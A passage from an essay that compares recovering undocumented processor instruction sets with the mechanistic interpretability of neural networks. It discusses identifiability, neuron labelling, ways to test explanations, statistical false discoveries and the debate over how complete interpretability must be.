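These alternatives form a space of at least 73,728 − 2,304 = 71,424 dimensions, if negative coefficients are allowed. The sparsity penalty eliminates most of them, but this relies on the assumption that the network uses few features at a time. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, call this the problem of identifiability, which is whether the available evidence could determine the answer. They consider it critical to understanding why interpretability produces false discoveries and highly variable results.

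The axes of the residual stream do not settle the matter, because they are largely arbitrary. Suppose that one layer produces the activation x and the next multiplies it by W. If R is a rotation, then

(W R⁻¹)(R x) = W x

so rotating the activation and adjusting the next layer's parameters changes every stored number but not the result. In many transformers, one could rotate the whole residual stream this way without affecting the output.

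Neurons are different because the activation function acts on each one separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, the neurons' axes are not interchangeable with rotated ones. This is the strongest reason to think networks might come close to having a discrete code. The list of neurons is finite and fixed, and Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If Cammarata is right that nearly all neurons have one main function, researchers may not need to choose among countless possible dictionaries.

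Reverse engineers also benefited from many programs sharing the same instruction set. PNF Software could test its disassembler on more than 100 million instructions because every program for a given GPU generation uses the same encoding. Progress was slower when little code was shared, as with the ADF7242 or malware that has its own instruction set.

Each training run likewise produces its own parameters. The universality hypothesis holds that similar features and circuits (groups of connected features) nevertheless appear in different networks, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat it as unproved. The evidence is better for related networks. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, reuses the functions the model's neurons already had. Researchers also have plenty of data for a single network, since they can run it on as much text as they like, but they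 lack a vocabulary that they can learn once and apply to thousands of unrelated networks.

A processor's designers also had reasons for their choices, which an analyst can try to guess. The reverse engineer Itay Yona recommends thinking like the programmer, according to *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), Nanda's notes on their conversation. This works less well on unusual hardware, such as the ADF7242, which broke three of Carne's four rules for sensible code. A network's developers choose its architecture and what it trains on, but not what each part should represent, so an analyst has no such intentions to guess.

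When operands were encoded in separate fields, DERIVE could vary them one at a time, which saved a great deal of work. The analysis took far longer on ARM, where some registers depended on each other.

A researcher can change any number in an activation without changing the rest, but learned directions overlap, so a change along one also affects the products with others. In the earlier example with three features in two dimensions, adding 1 in the direction of f₁ changes the product with f₂ by −0.5. Overlaps in a large dictionary are individually small but numerous. If the 73,728 directions for Gemma were random, the squared overlap between two of them would average 1/2,304, and a change of 1 along one direction would change the other products by amounts whose squares add up to about 32. Learned directions are not random, and the autoencoder's threshold removes many of these small effects,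 but changing one entry is still clearly different from changing the number in one register.

Networks can also compensate for a change. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. An experimenter who switches off one neuron and sees no effect therefore cannot conclude that the neuron is irrelevant. Like the 8086, a network does something with every pattern, so it raises no exception when an experimenter creates a combination of activations that would never occur in normal use.

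### Describing the parts

NVIDIA's disassembler gave Hayes and colleagues names for operations and operands, and DocumentSASS even found the names of the fields inside the disassembler. Without such a tool, the work took much longer and the results were less complete. libLISA needed months for most processors, and its instruction groups had no names. Koppe and colleagues could identify fewer than half of the instructions in AMD's microcode updates.

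The tool nvdisasm prints the instruction names that NVIDIA's engineers assigned, but no vendor tool contains the names of a network's features, because the company that trained the network doesn't know them either. Researchers use language models to label features, but the labels are guesses based on examples. Heap and colleagues obtained high label scores even for a network with random weights.

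A language model takes in text as tokens and outputs a set of probabilities for tokens. Because researchers know which words these tokens represent, they can name some neurons by what they make the model more likely to write. For example, an automated description of when Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron was active did not mention John, but the neuron's effect on the output was clear. This approach is probably less helpful for a neuron that tracks, say, sentence structure, since such a neuron might not favor any particular word.

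People recovering instruction sets also knew what they were likely to find. Yona points out that any processor must have ways to loop and to move data in memory. libLISA's templates were based on familiar calculations, and NVLift's developers could guess what IMAD does from a similar PTX instruction. Familiar concepts were less useful for the `batch_t` field, whose TILE setting had an effect its name did not suggest. They were also less useful for microinstructions that work on registers no program can read.

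Some of a network's features seem just as familiar, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But Sharkey and colleagues warn against assuming that networks generally think as people do, citing a model 1% the size of GPT-3 that predicts the next token better than humans can. They therefore distinguish reverse engineering, which starts by dividing the network into parts, from concept-based interpretability, which looks for human concepts inside it. Concept-based interpretability could miss a feature for which people have no concept.

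Estimates of how many neurons people can understand have risen sharply since 2023. That year, Anthropic rated neurons in a one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now puts the figure for Qwen3-32B at about 90%. The models, tools and criteria differed, so these results are not directly comparable, but they do show that earlier failures to understand neurons were weak evidence that the neurons had no clear function.

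Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron seems to have one meaning or several also depends on what counts as a single concept. They therefore group a neuron's activity by its role in the network's computations, and report that most neurons have either one role or one that is far more important than the rest. Chip researchers face a milder version of this problem. The instruction groups that Craaijo and colleagues found do not match the divisions in the manuals, but anyone can run the instructions to check that both descriptions predict the same results.

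### Testing the descriptions

Gai's byte-for-byte comparison was an exact test, since one wrong bit would have been a failure. Craaijo and colleagues had no perfect reference for what instructions do, and even Intel's roughly 4,700 pages of manuals contain mistakes. But they could check any formula they proposed against the chip, and in the emulation test the formulas' results matched the chip's at every step.

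An approximate test is much weaker than an exact one. Huerta and colleagues could not tell which GPU design was right from average errors on whole programs, so they had to rely on shorter, more specific tests.

In principle, researchers could also test an explanation of a neural network exactly, by replacing the network's activations with the ones the explanation predicts and requiring the same output. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes tests of this kind, but says that all existing methods score "precisely zero" on the strongest ones, so researchers have to use weaker tests, such as the simulation of neurons by Tigges and colleagues. Gao is still optimistic, arguing that researchers can improve their scores without a perfect definition of understanding, just as they have made AI much more capable without a perfect definition of general intelligence.

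Exactness is not enough, because a copy of the network's own parameters would match the network exactly and explain nothing. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose measuring both an explanation's complexity and its faithfulness, which is how well it matches the network. In their framework, combining the explanations of the parts must give the same result as explaining the behavior of the whole. They argue that researchers cannot objectively verify or compare explanations without a formal framework of this kind.

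Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is well defined. Even if they are right, a faithful explanation might be too long for anyone to use.

A partial answer is also less useful for a network than for an instruction set. NVLift supports fewer than a third of the instructions on Turing GPUs, but its users know which ones are missing. A dictionary that explains 85% of the variance generally leaves some error in every activation, and the researcher does not know which of the network's decisions depend on that error. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that simple explanations lose the many unusual cases that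 no simple rule gets right. These are often the cases where a system is dangerous. Their argument is strongest against explanations of a whole model, because an explanation that fails on rare inputs could still help a developer fix a common error.

Testing a method on known cases can reveal some of these problems in advance. Hsieh and colleagues tried DERIVE on six documented instruction sets, and InstrSem's results for RISC-V could be compared with a public specification. Good results were less convincing when the known cases were too narrow. For example, classifiers trained on Debian programs did not necessarily work on raw firmware.

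For networks, the closest equivalent is a test with features that the researchers created themselves. Korznikov and colleagues ran two such tests. In the more realistic one, most kinds of sparse autoencoder recovered no more than 9% of the features, even though they had the correct dictionary size. Sharkey and colleagues also discuss compiled networks, in which a program sets the parameters to carry out a known algorithm. These provide a complete answer to check against, but trained networks may be organized very differently.

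Researchers can also practice on cases where there should be nothing to find. Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Researchers can easily make the same mistake with a large dictionary. If they tested 73,728 meaningless entries and each had a 5% chance of passing, about 3,700 would pass.

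Méloux and colleagues cite similar false results from several interpretability methods, including some that use interventions. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives, such as the random networks Heap and colleagues used.

### What network researchers can do that chip researchers cannot

Researchers cannot directly read much of a chip's state, such as its cache contents and the internal registers that AMD's microcode uses. But if they have a neural network's parameters, they can run any input repeatedly, record every activation, and set any activation to a chosen value.

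Gradients are another advantage. A gradient measures how a very small change in each activation would affect the output, and a computer can calculate it for all the activations at once, using about as much compute as a few ordinary runs. Testing a million neurons separately would take a million runs. Chip researchers can't use gradients to study opcodes, because each bit of an opcode is either 0 or 1 and can't be changed by a small amount.

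A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If the output is ReLU(a − 1) and a is 0.5, the gradient is zero, although raising a to 2 would raise the output to 1. Researchers therefore need larger interventions to check conclusions drawn from gradients.

Tigges and colleagues also tested their descriptions by having a model write new text from them. Given only a neuron's description, the model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because a model given a description based on a coincidence in the examples would probably not write such text.

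Being able to observe and change everything in a network does not guarantee that researchers can understand it. *Complexity-theoretic limits on ANN reverse-engineering* proves that some basic searches for circuits are infeasible even if an approximate answer is enough. But proofs of this kind usually concern the hardest possible cases. Computer scientists have also proved that no program can decide every question about what other programs do, yet engineers regularly work out what particular programs do.

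Reverse engineers also have better tools than interpretability researchers do. In a comment on Nanda's notes, the reverse engineer Florian Magin writes that modern reverse engineering is feasible only because of decades of work on programs such as Ghidra, which automate much of the analysis. Chips may therefore be easier to reverse engineer than networks today partly because interpretability is a younger field.

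### Whether complete recovery is necessary

Yona told Nanda that software reverse engineers rarely try to understand a whole program. They look for the part that matters, such as the code that checks a serial number, and ignore most of the rest. Partial results are often enough when recovering an instruction set too, but they need to be more complete, because in variable-length code a single unknown instruction can prevent a disassembler from finding where the next one starts.

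*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and now tries to solve specific safety problems, measuring its progress on related tasks. Gao defends the ambitious goal because methods that work for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that people can't fully understand a model because it absorbs more detail about the world than one person can hold in mind.

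Gao's main example of progress came from changing the networks themselves. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behavior of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which at 64 channels each contain more than 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only by training new models with far fewer connections. Gao expects the method could extend to existing models.

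This is close to an alternative that *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)* contrasts with interpretability. Developers could build systems that are understandable from the start instead of taking apart systems that nobody understands. Similarly, the designer of a new processor can publish its instruction set so that nobody has to recover it.

### Features as variables

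Perhaps the best objection to the precedent is that a neural network already has a documented instruction set. In Olah's list of parallels, the network's architecture corresponds to the processor and its features to variables. Anyone can look up the operations of an open transformer model, which include matrix products, activation functions and attention. Learning a feature basis would then be like finding the variables in a program whose instruction set is known.

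Nanda's notes support this view. Yona considers turning a binary into assembly text the easy part, with most of the work coming afterwards. According to the notes, an important difference at that later stage is that software usually stores its inputs in standard formats, while finding out how a network represents things takes a lot of effort. Magin similarly expects that network researchers could borrow methods engineers use after converting a program into a graph of its operations, but would have much less use for the earlier steps.

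The objection is convincing for sparse autoencoders. Sharkey and colleagues point out that these describe activations rather than the mechanisms that produce and use them. A dictionary entry might show that a car is in a picture, but not what the network does with that information. Olah also notes that a variable gets its meaning from the operations that use it. The nearest precedent in the GPU work may therefore be CuLifter, which infers whether a register holds an integer or a floating-point number from the instructions that use it. CuLifter's task was much easier because the instructions were already known and there were only a few possible data types.

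A documented machine can run a program that contains another, undocumented instruction set. For example, malware with its own emulator can run on an ordinary x86 processor, but Intel's manuals do not explain the emulator's virtual instructions. A network could similarly use its matrix products to implement a set of learned operations. The comparison is imperfect because an emulator must contain rules for each virtual instruction, which analysts can search for, while a network does not have to keep its operations separate.

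The objection is also weaker for neurons than for directions in activation space. Each neuron computes an activation from its input, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. A neuron therefore resembles an instruction as well as a variable, because it has both a condition and an effect. Researchers already know where each neuron is and which numbers it reads and writes, but not how the rest of the network uses the result. Wan and colleagues were in a similar position with SASS when they had the instructions' names and operands but still had to find out what each instruction did.
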